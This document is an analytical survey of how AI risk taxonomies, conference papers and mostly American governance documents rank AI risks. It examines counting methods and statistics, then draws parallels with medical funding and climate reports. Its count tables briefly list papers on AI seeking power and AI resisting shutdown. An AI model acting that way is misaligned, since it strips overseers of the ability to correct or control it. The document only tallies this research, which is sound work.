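Much AI safety research never appears at a conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, included preprints from 35 research groups and other authors, as well as peer-reviewed work, in their collection of 1,780 safety papers. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT since 2018. Both collections run to July 2025. Their similar sizes result from how the papers were gathered and are not evidence that the two fields are equally large.

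One of the two authors read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three risks from a detailed list. A selection of the counts:

| Risk | Papers |
|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 |
| Lack of suitable measures of fairness | 319 |
| Suboptimal modelling choices | 282 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 |
| Lack of interpretability | 132 |
| AI seeking power or resources as a means to other goals | 120 |
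| People trusting AI too much or too little | 105 |
| Poor coordination between AI systems | 66 |
| New or more effective cyberattacks | 40 |
| AI resisting shutdown | 34 |
| Design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | 21 |
| Political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups | 20 |
| Emotional dependency on AI | 17 |
| Job losses and wage polarisation | 15 |
| Deskilling and over-automation | 9 |
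| Psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by AI | 5 |
| AI consciousness and welfare | 3 |

Bias in automated decisions appears in almost a quarter of the 3,555 papers, forty times as often as the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The most common safety risk, suboptimal modelling choices, is an ordinary engineering problem that has little to do with frontier AI specifically. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "safety" much more broadly than Silva and Oduro, and their collection includes many papers on noisy data, robots and systems that meet unfamiliar conditions.

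The counts confirm that few papers cover deskilling (nine) or emotional dependency (17), though slightly more than Chalkidis and Søgaard's search suggests. Nobody has independently checked this part of the coding, so close counts, such as 20 and 21, should be read as equal.

The two fields rarely discuss each other's ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the full texts and rate each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the concerns of both. The model scored 95.4% of the papers low on both measures. Counting papers from only one field therefore gives that field's ranking of risks. Discrimination ranks first at AIES and FAccT, and technical failures rank first in the safety collection.

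### Laws and policy documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses the same 24 subdomains as the repository, so it is the easiest of these counts to compare with the taxonomies. Its documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The initiative says that the current map covers more than 1,000 documents from the archive as of 23 March 2026, and that a language model classified them.

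These subdomains appear in the most documents:

- security weaknesses in AI systems
- governance failure
- lack of capability or robustness
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

And these appear in the fewest:

- AI welfare and rights
- multi-agent risks
- devaluation of human effort
- concentration of power
- environmental harm

Governance failure should probably come off the first list. The subdomain covers institutions that fail to manage AI, but a law that sets up an oversight body uses much of the same vocabulary. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to overstate a document's coverage when the document contains language about governance. An earlier version of the map included a warning that the model's classifications for this category were too unreliable to support its high position.

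According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents in their pilot. Governance failure, security weaknesses and lack of transparency ranked highest in the pilot, and the bottom three were the same as in the current map. Because the pilot and the current map also share most of their documents, this match shows mainly that the method gives stable results. A fuller validation is still under way.

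Most of the documents are in English and come from the United States, mainly from the federal government, and many are only proposals. The map is therefore a guide to what American lawmakers and officials have written about AI, not to the law in force or to what governments elsewhere care about.

### Where the orders conflict

| Corpus | What leads | What trails |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk taxonomies (Slattery and colleagues) | Unfair discrimination; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | AI welfare; multi-agent risks |
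| Safety papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva and Oduro) | Interpretability; red-teaming | AI welfare; biological risk |
| Ethics papers at the same conferences (Silva and Oduro) | Privacy; unfair allocation of resources and opportunities | Anti-discrimination law; public-sector AI |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Interpretability; alignment training | AI welfare; biological risk |
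| Machine-learning and language-processing papers, five areas (Chalkidis and Søgaard) | Information hazards; discrimination and hate speech | Cognitive and mental health |
| Safety and ethics papers, 2025 and earlier (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) | Bias in automated decisions; lack of fairness measures | AI-enabled incitement to violence; AI-enabled harassment |
| Governance documents, mostly American (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Security weaknesses; lack of capability or robustness | AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

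AI welfare gets the least attention, or close to it, wherever it has its own category. The ranking of most other risks depends on which documents are surveyed.

Weapons have the widest gap between how often taxonomies mention them and how many papers study them. Three in five taxonomies mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, but biological risk was the main topic of only one safety paper in Silva and Oduro's corpus and three in the 2019–2026 count. The taxonomy category is broader, since a taxonomy counts even if it mentions only cyberattacks, but that can't explain the whole gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints from safety groups and counted biological, chemical and nuclear weapons together, and they still found only 21 papers.

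Misinformation is the least mentioned of the repository's seven domains, but it falls within one of the two largest areas in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the categories are defined. The repository puts deliberate disinformation under malicious use, whereas Chalkidis and Søgaard group it with unintentional factual errors, a standard problem for language model developers. Silva and Oduro put truthfulness in a separate class with reliability, and count only 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse.

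Lack of transparency appears in only 30% of the taxonomies, ranking 17th of the 24 subdomains. Yet it is among the five subdomains that governance documents cover most, and interpretability, the closest research topic, is the largest topic in both counts of conference safety papers. This may be because transparency helps reduce many other harms. Researchers and regulators would then work on it for that reason, while authors who list harms might not list its absence.

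Environmental harm and concentration of power get more attention in taxonomies than in laws. In the repository, concentration of power ranks eighth and environmental harm ninth, each appearing in about two fifths of the documents, but both are in the bottom five of the governance map. The environment also gets little attention at the ten conferences, which had only 33 papers on environmental and societal impact in six years.

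Multi-agent risks rank second to last in both the taxonomies and the governance documents, but researchers do study them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tagged 66 papers with poor coordination between AI systems and 66 with conflicts between the systems' goals. Each count is higher than the count for cyberattacks and three times the count for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

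## How much of a share comes from the way of counting?

Counting the same papers differently can nearly double a category's share or move the category from first place to fourth. Such changes can come from merging two categories, allowing a second label per paper or dividing by a different total.

### Splitting and merging categories

In the MIT AI Risk Repository, 7% of the entries are about AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) and 5% are about dangerous capabilities. Slattery and colleagues kept the two in one subdomain until their third round of revisions. If they had never split it, it would have about 12% of the entries and be the largest subdomain, ahead of toxic content and lack of capability at 8% each.

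Merging misalignment and dangerous capabilities would hardly change document coverage. Of the 72 documents that supplied entries, 35 mention misalignment and 19 mention dangerous capabilities, but 17 mention both. The merged category would therefore appear in 35 + 19 − 17 = 37 documents, or 51%, compared with 49% for misalignment alone. A merger adds the two categories' entry shares together, but coverage grows only by the documents that weren't already in the larger category. Coverage is the safer measure here because almost all the documents that mention dangerous capabilities also mention misalignment.

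The same problem affects the seven domains, which have between two and six subdomains each. AI system safety has the most entries (26%) and privacy and security comes fifth (13%). When each share is divided by the domain's number of subdomains, privacy and security comes first (6.5%) and AI system safety comes fourth (4.3%). Neither ranking is the correct one, because a domain with six subdomains may be a bigger subject, or the team may just have divided it more finely.

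Whether a share is above average depends on the number of categories. The average share is 4.2% across the repository's 24 subdomains, but it would be 7.7% across the 13 categories that Uuk and colleagues use for systemic risks. A risk with 6% of the entries would therefore be above average in the first scheme and below average in the second. A researcher can check for this effect by ranking the categories at two or three levels of detail and seeing which ones stay near the top.

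### One label per item

Suppose that a coder has 100 risks to sort. Thirty concern only fraud, 25 concern only privacy, and 25 concern other things. The remaining 20 concern both fraud and privacy, for example criminals who get personal data out of a chatbot and use it to impersonate the victim. The result depends on what she does with those 20:

| Rule for the 20 overlapping risks | Fraud | Privacy |
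|---|---|---|
| Put them all under fraud | 50% | 25% |
| Put them all under privacy | 30% | 45% |
| Give them both labels | 50% | 45% |

Under either single-label rule, one category looks much larger than the other. When a risk can have two labels, the two categories are nearly the same size, and the table shows that they share 20 risks.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, uses a version of the MIT taxonomy and allows several domain labels per incident, whereas Slattery and colleagues allow only one per entry. Silva and Oduro let their model record a secondary topic for each conference paper, but their published counts use only the primary one. A recount with the secondary topics would show, for instance, whether papers on biological risk were counted under red-teaming.

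### What the corpus leaves out

A count of machine-learning conference papers misses those published in biosecurity journals or by policy institutes. Silva and Oduro found 761 papers on interpretability and one on biological risk. Suppose their ten conferences publish half of all interpretability papers but only 1% of all papers on AI and biological risk. The full totals would then be about 1,520 and 100, a ratio of 15 to one instead of 761 to one. These percentages are invented, and one paper is too small a sample to extrapolate from. But the conferences surely publish a larger share of the work on some topics than on others, and any such difference distorts a ranking based on their paper counts.

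The repository also excludes documents about a single category of risk, so its figures measure only the attention of people who write broad lists. A hundred new papers about biological weapons alone would leave all the figures unchanged.

Search terms can also favour a topic. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which came before their comparison of safety and ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers from two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. Each paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The review sorts the risks into eight types. The largest is "noise and outliers", which covers problems such as wrongly labelled or corrupted data. The smallest is "undesirable behavior", which includes whether an AI system would let people correct it.

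Statisticians and engineers have used "robust" for decades to describe methods that cope with noisy data, so a search for the word unsurprisingly found many irrelevant papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that they missed many preprints, as well as the discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much of the writing about misaligned AI appears. They also stopped searching in November 2023. Searching elsewhere would test directly whether such gaps change the order of the categories.

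### Methods that serve several risks

Interpretability is a method with many uses, from detecting deception to finding racial bias, so a list that puts it beside biological risk mixes methods with risks.

Counting papers under methods could greatly reduce the totals for catastrophic risks. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 1,581 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers, while the four topics they treat as catastrophic risks account for 28, or 1.3%. If one in 20 of the method papers was about a catastrophic risk, the catastrophic-risk total would rise from 28 to 107, or 4.9% of safety papers. If one in four was, the total would rise to 423, or 19%.

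Abstracts alone are not enough to tell which of these figures is most accurate, because 37% of the safety papers describe no harm in their abstracts, by Silva and Oduro's coding. A better count would give each paper one label for its method and another for the risks it addresses, with "no particular risk" as an option. That would require reading the full papers and probably asking some of the researchers which risks they meant to address.

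### Documents that repeat one another

The repository counts three papers by Weidinger's team and two successive reports by Bengio's as five separate documents. The 2023 Weidinger paper covers every subdomain that the 2022 paper covers, plus two more. This overlap inflates the shares of the subdomains the team tends to write about. Unequal performance across groups appears in 12 of the 72 documents, or one in six. If the three Weidinger papers count as one, it appears in 10 of 70, or one in seven.

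That is a small change, but the Weidinger papers have a second influence that is harder to measure. Slattery and colleagues started their taxonomy from the 2022 paper, so its risks had categories from the beginning. Removing the paper from the count wouldn't remove its influence on the categories. Measuring that influence would require repeating the whole synthesis from a different starting point.

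Entries from the same document aren't independent either. An author who lists one kind of privacy violation is likely to list several, so 1,506 entries from 72 documents contain much less information than 1,506 entries by different authors would. Resampling whole documents shows how much a share depends on a few of them.

The invented example from the start, with three documents and twenty risks, is small enough to do by hand. Privacy had 50% of the entries, and all of them came from document A. Now draw three documents at random from A, B and C, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculate the share. There are 27 equally likely draws:

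| Times document A is drawn | Number of draws | Privacy's share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 71% |
| 3 | 1 | 83% |

Three documents are too few to estimate a share precisely, and the range from 0% to 83% reflects that. For the repository, a computer would draw 72 documents a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It would be best to draw the Weidinger papers as a single unit. Slattery and colleagues don't report such ranges, but anyone could calculate them from their public database.

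### Small numbers

McLean and colleagues found 16 articles on the risks of AGI, two of which (12.5%) assessed whether existing risk-management and legal standards would be adequate for AGI. If one more of the 16 had done so, the share would have been 19%, and if one fewer had, it would have been 6%.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed proportion p in a sample of n items, its two ends are

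(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.125 and n = 16, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 36%. The articles could therefore have come from a literature in which one in 28 deals with existing standards, or one in which more than a third do.

The formula assumes that the items are a random sample. McLean and colleagues kept every article that met their criteria, so the interval is meaningful only if we treat those articles as a sample of what researchers might have published. That seems reasonable for small counts, where a single author's change of plans can alter the result. In the repository, AI welfare appears in two of 72 documents and multi-agent risks in five. The intervals are roughly 0.8% to 10% and 3% to 15%, so the bottom two subdomains could easily have been in the opposite order.

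Silva and Oduro give Wilson intervals for their main percentages. They point out that the intervals cover sampling error but not classification mistakes, which can be the bigger problem for a rare category.

Suppose five of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2019–2026 conference count are about some rare topic. A classifier finds all five, but it also wrongly assigns 1% of the other papers to the topic. That adds 0.01 × 2,323 ≈ 23 false cases. The published count would be 28, and more than four fifths of it would be wrong. The same error rate would add only about 17 papers to the 657 on interpretability.

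A very low count can't include many false positives. The 2019–2026 count includes three papers on biological risk, so missed papers are the greater worry there. A classifier that misses two thirds of a topic would count only three of nine papers.

To guard against classification errors, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compares the risks that developers and researchers describe with harms in the news, had a language model classify each incident three times and counted only categories that came up at least twice. If a model makes a particular mistake at random 10% of the time, it will make that mistake in at least two of three runs only 2.8% of the time. But if an ambiguous definition causes the mistake, the model will probably make it all three times, and the vote won't help.

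### Whether two coders agree

Ambiguous definitions are easier to detect when two people, or two models, code the same items separately. The percentage of items they agree on, though the obvious measure, can be very high even when they are bad at finding the items that matter.

Suppose that two coders read the same 100 papers and each marks five as being about biological risk, with only two papers in common. They agree on 94 of the 100 papers, but this high agreement comes mostly from the 92 that neither marked.

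Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each coder had marked five papers at random, both would say yes 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and both would say no 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.37 is poor for a count that people want to rely on.

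Of the studies that counted conference papers, Silva and Oduro's made the most thorough checks. They had a second language model, from a different family, repeat both stages of the classification on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89, on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics at the first stage. They agreed 85% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.46, on whether safety or ethics was central enough for the paper to stay in the study.

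Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label, but they argue that kappa is too harsh here because it falls sharply when most items get the same answer, and 77% of the papers passed this test. They therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.79. Their point is fair for this label, but AC1 would be misleading for a rare topic. In the example of the two coders, AC1 is 0.93 even though the coders agreed on only two of the eight papers that either had marked. For rare categories, a count such as "two of eight" is more informative than any of the coefficients.

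One of the two authors then judged the cases where the models disagreed, siding with the original model in 29 of 34 cases on centrality and 96 of 131 across all the labels. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that a single human judge can't show whether humans would agree with one another, and that their check can't find papers that both models got wrong. They report agreement on topics only for broad groups, so there is no separate agreement figure for biological risk or AI welfare.

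The repository has less of this kind of evidence. Before screening titles and abstracts, the two screeners tested themselves on the same 23 records and agreed on 21. Two people later checked 10% of the full texts, which would be about nine documents, and agreed on all of them. But only one person assigned each risk to a category, the step that determines the shares. Slattery and colleagues say doing the extraction and coding in duplicate would reduce the risk of error and bias.

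Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also concede that their choice of keywords for the 383 papers introduced some bias, but they expect its effect to be minimal because there were so many papers. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but bias doesn't. For example, someone who reads "robust" too broadly will do so just as often in the last hundred papers as in the first.

Agreement figures are also imprecise when the sample is small. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in measuring AI systems, a second expert classified 20 incidents and agreed with the author every time, for a kappa of 1.00. The paper presents this as strong evidence that its six classes are unambiguous, but 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 84% (the lower end of the Wilson interval), which would put kappa at about 0.8. The sample also included only five of the six classes.

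A larger random sample can still miss rare categories. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, measured agreement between coders on a random 150 incidents. It reported the figures from before the coders discussed their differences, which is good practice because coders who have settled their differences agree by definition. However, only two incidents in the whole dataset were mainly about human rights and civil liberties, and there is a 79% chance that a random 150 would include neither. The study sensibly describes such categories as too rare to characterise. To check agreement on a rare category, a researcher needs to deliberately include all its items, as Silva and Oduro did with their 254 papers on race, and add a sample of items that the first coder left out of it.

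### The same papers under another definition

Two coders can agree perfectly while using a definition that other people would reject. Recounting the same documents under a competing scheme addresses this.

Silva and Oduro compared their classification with the one in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), using the 4,317 papers that were in both datasets. Roytburg and Miller labeled 2,091 of these papers as ethics, and Silva and Oduro's model gave 81% of them the same label. The model labeled as safety only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had put in that category. It classified most of the remaining 73% as reliability or general machine learning.

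Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva and Oduro limit safety mainly to highly capable systems and the threats of misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Adding up their results for all the shared papers gives these totals:

| | Roytburg and Miller's labels | Silva and Oduro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 48% | about 45% |
| Safety | 44% | about 16% |

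Safety and ethics are almost the same size under one definition, but ethics is nearly three times as large under the other. Both counts use the same papers, so the whole difference comes from the labels. Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety add the reliability papers to the safety papers.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* classifies the same risks under both the repository's own labels and a taxonomy from Google DeepMind, which a language model applied. It also gives confidence intervals for the differences between its sources, so readers can see whether a gap between two percentages is larger than chance would explain. A gap that appears under both taxonomies is much less likely to result from where one of them draws its category boundaries.

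### Dividing by the right number

The 761 interpretability papers are 35% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, 12% of their safety and ethics papers combined, and 1.1% of all papers at the ten conferences. The choice of denominator can also reverse a trend. Between 2020 and 2025, the group of topics that includes interpretability fell from 56% to 33% of safety papers but rose from 0.3% to 2.1% of all accepted papers. Reporting both shares prevents someone from using only one to claim that researchers are losing interest in understanding AI models or that their interest has grown sevenfold.

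Sometimes the division is wrong. The repository's supplement reports that 65 of 74 documents, or 85%, include risks caused by humans. The correct figure is 88%, or 90% without the two documents that supplied no entries. The other eight percentages in the passage are also one to three points too low for a total of 74. Six of the nine percentages would be right for a total of 75, so they may come from a slightly different version of the collection.

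The subdomain percentages have a similar problem. According to the supplement, they exclude the two empty documents, which leaves 72. But it gives 34% for loss of human agency, which is impossible with 72 documents, since 24 would round to 33% and 25 to 35%. A total of 73 fits every percentage in the table. The discrepancy is at most about one percentage point, which matters only for subdomains that were nearly tied.

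## Why do researchers write more about some risks than others?

Even if every paper about AI risks were counted and correctly labeled, the category shares would not rank the risks by severity, because researchers don't choose topics by severity alone. They also need money, data, a method that is likely to work, and a journal or conference that will accept the result.

Some of the difference is reasonable. Medicine already has treatments for many complications of childbirth, but they don't reach everyone who needs them. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe et al., 2020) uses this example to explain why the amount of research on a disease shouldn't be expected to be proportional to the harm it does. More research would do little for women who can't get to a clinic.

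### Five proposed causes

Chalkidis and Søgaard, who found hardly any papers on deskilling and addiction, suggest five reasons why companies and universities concentrate on other risks:

- Regulatory compliance: companies have to obey the law, so they give priority to risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination.
- Corporate incentives: companies want people to find their products useful and trustworthy and to feel comfortable with them. Fixing factual errors builds trust, and blocking insults keeps users comfortable.
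- Tangibility: anyone can spot an insult or a violent image in a single output, but no single output reveals that a user's memory is getting worse.
- Easy progress: with a set of labelled examples, a researcher can build a detector for abusive text and publish a paper on it. To study dependence on a chatbot, she would have to follow whole conversations, and probably many of them.
- Industry influence on academia: companies have more money and computing power and hire away much of the talent, so academics tend to follow the companies' choice of topics.

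Chalkidis and Søgaard say that the list is incomplete and rests heavily on their own perception. Other studies support parts of it.

There is fairly good evidence that corporate incentives influence which risks researchers write about. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to train models on human feedback. Researchers first developed this training for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and therefore easier to sell. The three companies had published no papers on multi-agent safety or controlling untrustworthy models.

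Regulation is harder to confirm as a cause. If it were the main one, companies would keep publishing on discrimination, which is illegal in many settings. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, and found that only the academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. But Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers have discussed discrimination in their model documentation from early on. Both findings can be true, because a company may test each new model for bias as the law requires and publish the results in a technical report without doing any new research.

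Tangibility can't be the whole explanation either. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that false information is harder to identify than violent or sexual content, since someone has to check the facts, yet they count far more papers on it. In this case the companies' interest in being trusted seems to outweigh the difficulty.

Interpretability was the second-largest group in Delaney and colleagues' collection, with 19 papers, probably partly because it is easier to work on. They note that a researcher can improve interpretability methods without access to the largest models, and that the work suits academic publishing.

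Academics read what companies publish. Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI papers of all kinds, dividing the credit for joint papers among the institutions involved, and found that company papers averaged about 78 citations each and university papers about 22. This shows that company research is influential, but not that it changed which topics academics chose.

They also found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with a group of risks that arise once people are using AI, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and copyright violations. Companies have an obvious motive to avoid publishing bad news about their own products. Universities have much less of one, but their figure was only 6%, so something else must be discouraging them.

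### Data, funding, delay and secrecy

Strauss and colleagues think universities lack the data to study some risks. Companies have logs of how people use their models and reports of what went wrong, and outside researchers can rarely get either. An academic who wants to know whether a chatbot persuades people to make bad investments may have no conversations to study.

Datasets and benchmarks (standard tests) can also make a popular topic more popular. Chalkidis and Søgaard give the example of abusive language, which attracted interest early. Researchers built datasets and tests for it, which made later papers easier to write. Where such resources don't exist, as in some areas of malicious use, academics may not be able to work at all. This is plausible, but neither team tested it. One test would be to count the papers on a topic before and after the release of a major dataset.

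Funders choose topics too. In the count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, 120 papers credit the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgments, and ten credit the next most common philanthropic funder. A single grantmaker could therefore multiply the number of papers on a topic that has only two or three. It can't explain the growth of the whole field, though, because the share of safety papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

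New risks also take time to reach the literature. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the same three conferences, safety papers made up 1.0% of accepted papers in 2022, 1.5% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024. Part of the lag is the time it takes to do a study and get it through peer review, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the latest safety research often appears in preprints and blog posts instead.

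The delay is longer for harms that develop slowly. No study of how five years of ChatGPT use affects people's writing can finish before late 2027. This delay partly explains the lack of papers on deskilling, and it would exist even if everyone agreed that the risk was serious.

Finally, some researchers do the work but don't publish it. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and the company would rather not share it with competitors. A paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Sometimes nobody wants to write the paper.

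These reasons apply to some topics more than others. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, but think some work on resisting attacks is safer kept private. Researchers have even more reason to hold back a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Paper counts therefore probably understate work on biological weapons more than work on discrimination. How much more is unknown, since unpublished papers are hard to count.

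### Medical research and the burden of disease

Nobody has measured how much harm each AI risk will do, so we don't know how strongly all these causes skew the literature. Researchers have measured the harm done by diseases, usually in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

In 1999, Gross and colleagues compared this burden with spending on 29 conditions by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. The number of people who had a condition was unrelated to the money spent on it, and the number of deaths was only weakly related. DALYs were the best predictor, but they explained 39% of the variation in funding.

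Around the same time, the US Congress asked for a review of how the NIH set its priorities, and the reviewers recommended giving more weight to the burden of disease. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, then repeated the comparison with funding from 2006. DALYs explained 33% of the variation, slightly less than before. Five of the conditions show how far apart funding and burden can be:

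| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 | DALYs lost in North America, 2004 | Funding per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | $2,902 million | 583,000 | $4,980 |
| Breast cancer | $718 million | 684,000 | $1,050 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | $398 million | 3,048,000 | $131 |
| Depression | $335 million | 4,564,000 | $73 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67 million | 1,647,000 | $41 |

For each year of healthy life lost, AIDS received about 120 times as much NIH funding as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. This doesn't prove that the NIH was wrong, because AIDS does far more damage outside North America, and its burden within North America is low partly because earlier research produced effective drugs. Charities may also have had some influence. Gillum and colleagues found that conditions whose charities raised more money also got more from the NIH, even after adjusting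 for years of healthy life lost.

A more recent paper, *The persistence of very low correlations* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024), found that burden explained less than 3% of the variation in NIH funding across 27 conditions, or less than 10% without HIV/AIDS. Most of the gap between 3% and 33% seems to arise because Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which treat a doubling from $20 million to $40 million the same as a doubling from $1 billion to $2 billion. Without logarithms, a few very large numbers dominate the result. A straight line fitted to the plain dollar amounts in Gillum and colleagues' own table explains less than 1% of the variation, or about 8% without AIDS. So burden helps to predict the rough size of a disease's budget but is almost useless for predicting the exact dollar amount.

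A disease's past NIH funding predicts its current funding better than its burden does. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) studied 46 diseases and found that funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variation in funding in 2019, whereas burden in 2019 explained 29%. This alone doesn't show that the NIH ignores burden, because the 2008 budgets may already have reflected it. But diseases whose burden grew more between 2008 and 2019 were hardly more likely to get a larger increase in funding (the correlation was 0.08). Ballreich and colleagues think the most important reason may be that scientists who have spent years learning about one disease have good reasons to argue for continued funding. AI researchers who have spent years on interpretability or fairness presumably have similar reasons to argue for continued funding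 of their own fields.

*Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) linked almost 3.8 million papers to 111 conditions. A condition's global burden explained none of the variation in the number of papers published about it the following year, but the size of the market for treatment predicted that number. Market size here is the disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) lost in each country multiplied by that country's income per person, then added up across countries, so a year of life lost in a rich country counts for more. Each extra $10 billion of market size went with 3.6% more papers.

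Within countries, however, researchers published about 74% more papers on a disease for every 10 million DALYs their country lost to it. So researchers do respond to need, but mostly to need in their own countries, and most of them live in rich countries.

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found the same pattern for 134 diseases. High-income countries bear about 10% of the world's disease burden but produce close to 80% of the papers. Diseases that affect high-income countries more, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's, cause 13% of the global burden and get 34% of the papers. Diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, cause 14% of the burden and get 4% of the papers.

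Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also looked for causes. The 23 large drug companies in their study researched much the same mix of diseases as publicly funded researchers did. The most prestigious journals showed no clear preference for the diseases of rich countries. But scientists in middle-income countries received fewer citations when they studied diseases of poorer countries, which could push ambitious scientists in Brazil or India away from their own countries' health problems. The study didn't test the other factor they consider most important, which is whether scientists expect to make progress on a disease.

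### High temperatures in climate reports

In climate research, we can compare how often a risk is mentioned with how likely it is, instead of how harmful it is. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) searched for every temperature given in degrees Celsius in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. They compared how often each amount of warming was mentioned with its estimated probability if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, a level common in scenarios for the end of the century.

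| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | about two thirds | just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | under 1% |

More than half of the mentions of warming levels were of 1.5 °C. Jehn and colleagues think the most obvious explanation is that scientists supply the research policymakers ask for. Governments had set targets of 2 °C and 1.5 °C and asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5 °C. Jehn and colleagues also suspect that climate scientists lean towards undramatic results after years of being accused of alarmism.

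The true gap is probably smaller than this. Many studies of climate impacts name an emissions scenario instead of a temperature. One of the most common, RCP8.5, implies 4–5 °C of warming by 2100, but a search for "4 °C" won't find a paper that mentions only the scenario. The probabilities also come from a 2015 estimate, and newer projections give extreme warming a lower probability.

Other errors make the gap look smaller than it is. Many of the high temperatures mentioned in the reports are unrelated to future global warming. For example, one of the three mentions of 8 °C in a long IPCC report concerns salmon. The IPCC itself has said that there are few estimates of the total impact of warming above 3 °C. Since damage is likely to rise faster than temperature, the gap would also be wider if mentions were compared with expected harm instead of probability.

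The focus on low temperatures is fairly recent. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) found that the first four IPCC assessments paid about equal attention to warming above and below 2 °C. In the sixth, only 14% of temperature mentions were above 2 °C. If political targets can shift the focus of a mature science this much, new AI laws could plausibly shift the focus of AI risk research too.

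### Dung beetles and human extinction

For *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared how many papers the Scopus database listed for "dung beetle", "Star Trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". He found it striking how little academics had written about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, compared with less important topics. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical chapter on his work, the search found about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. The critics repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction.

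They object that the result depends on the search term. Scopus had 7,166 papers on genocide, and they found a great deal of research on specific dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. A virologist who studies deadly pandemics has no particular reason to use the words "human extinction". Bostrom acknowledges in a note that many academics have written about individual existential risks. In JSTOR, a library of mostly humanities and social science publications, "human extinction" returned 66,809 results, probably because JSTOR searches whole texts and so picks up passing mentions.

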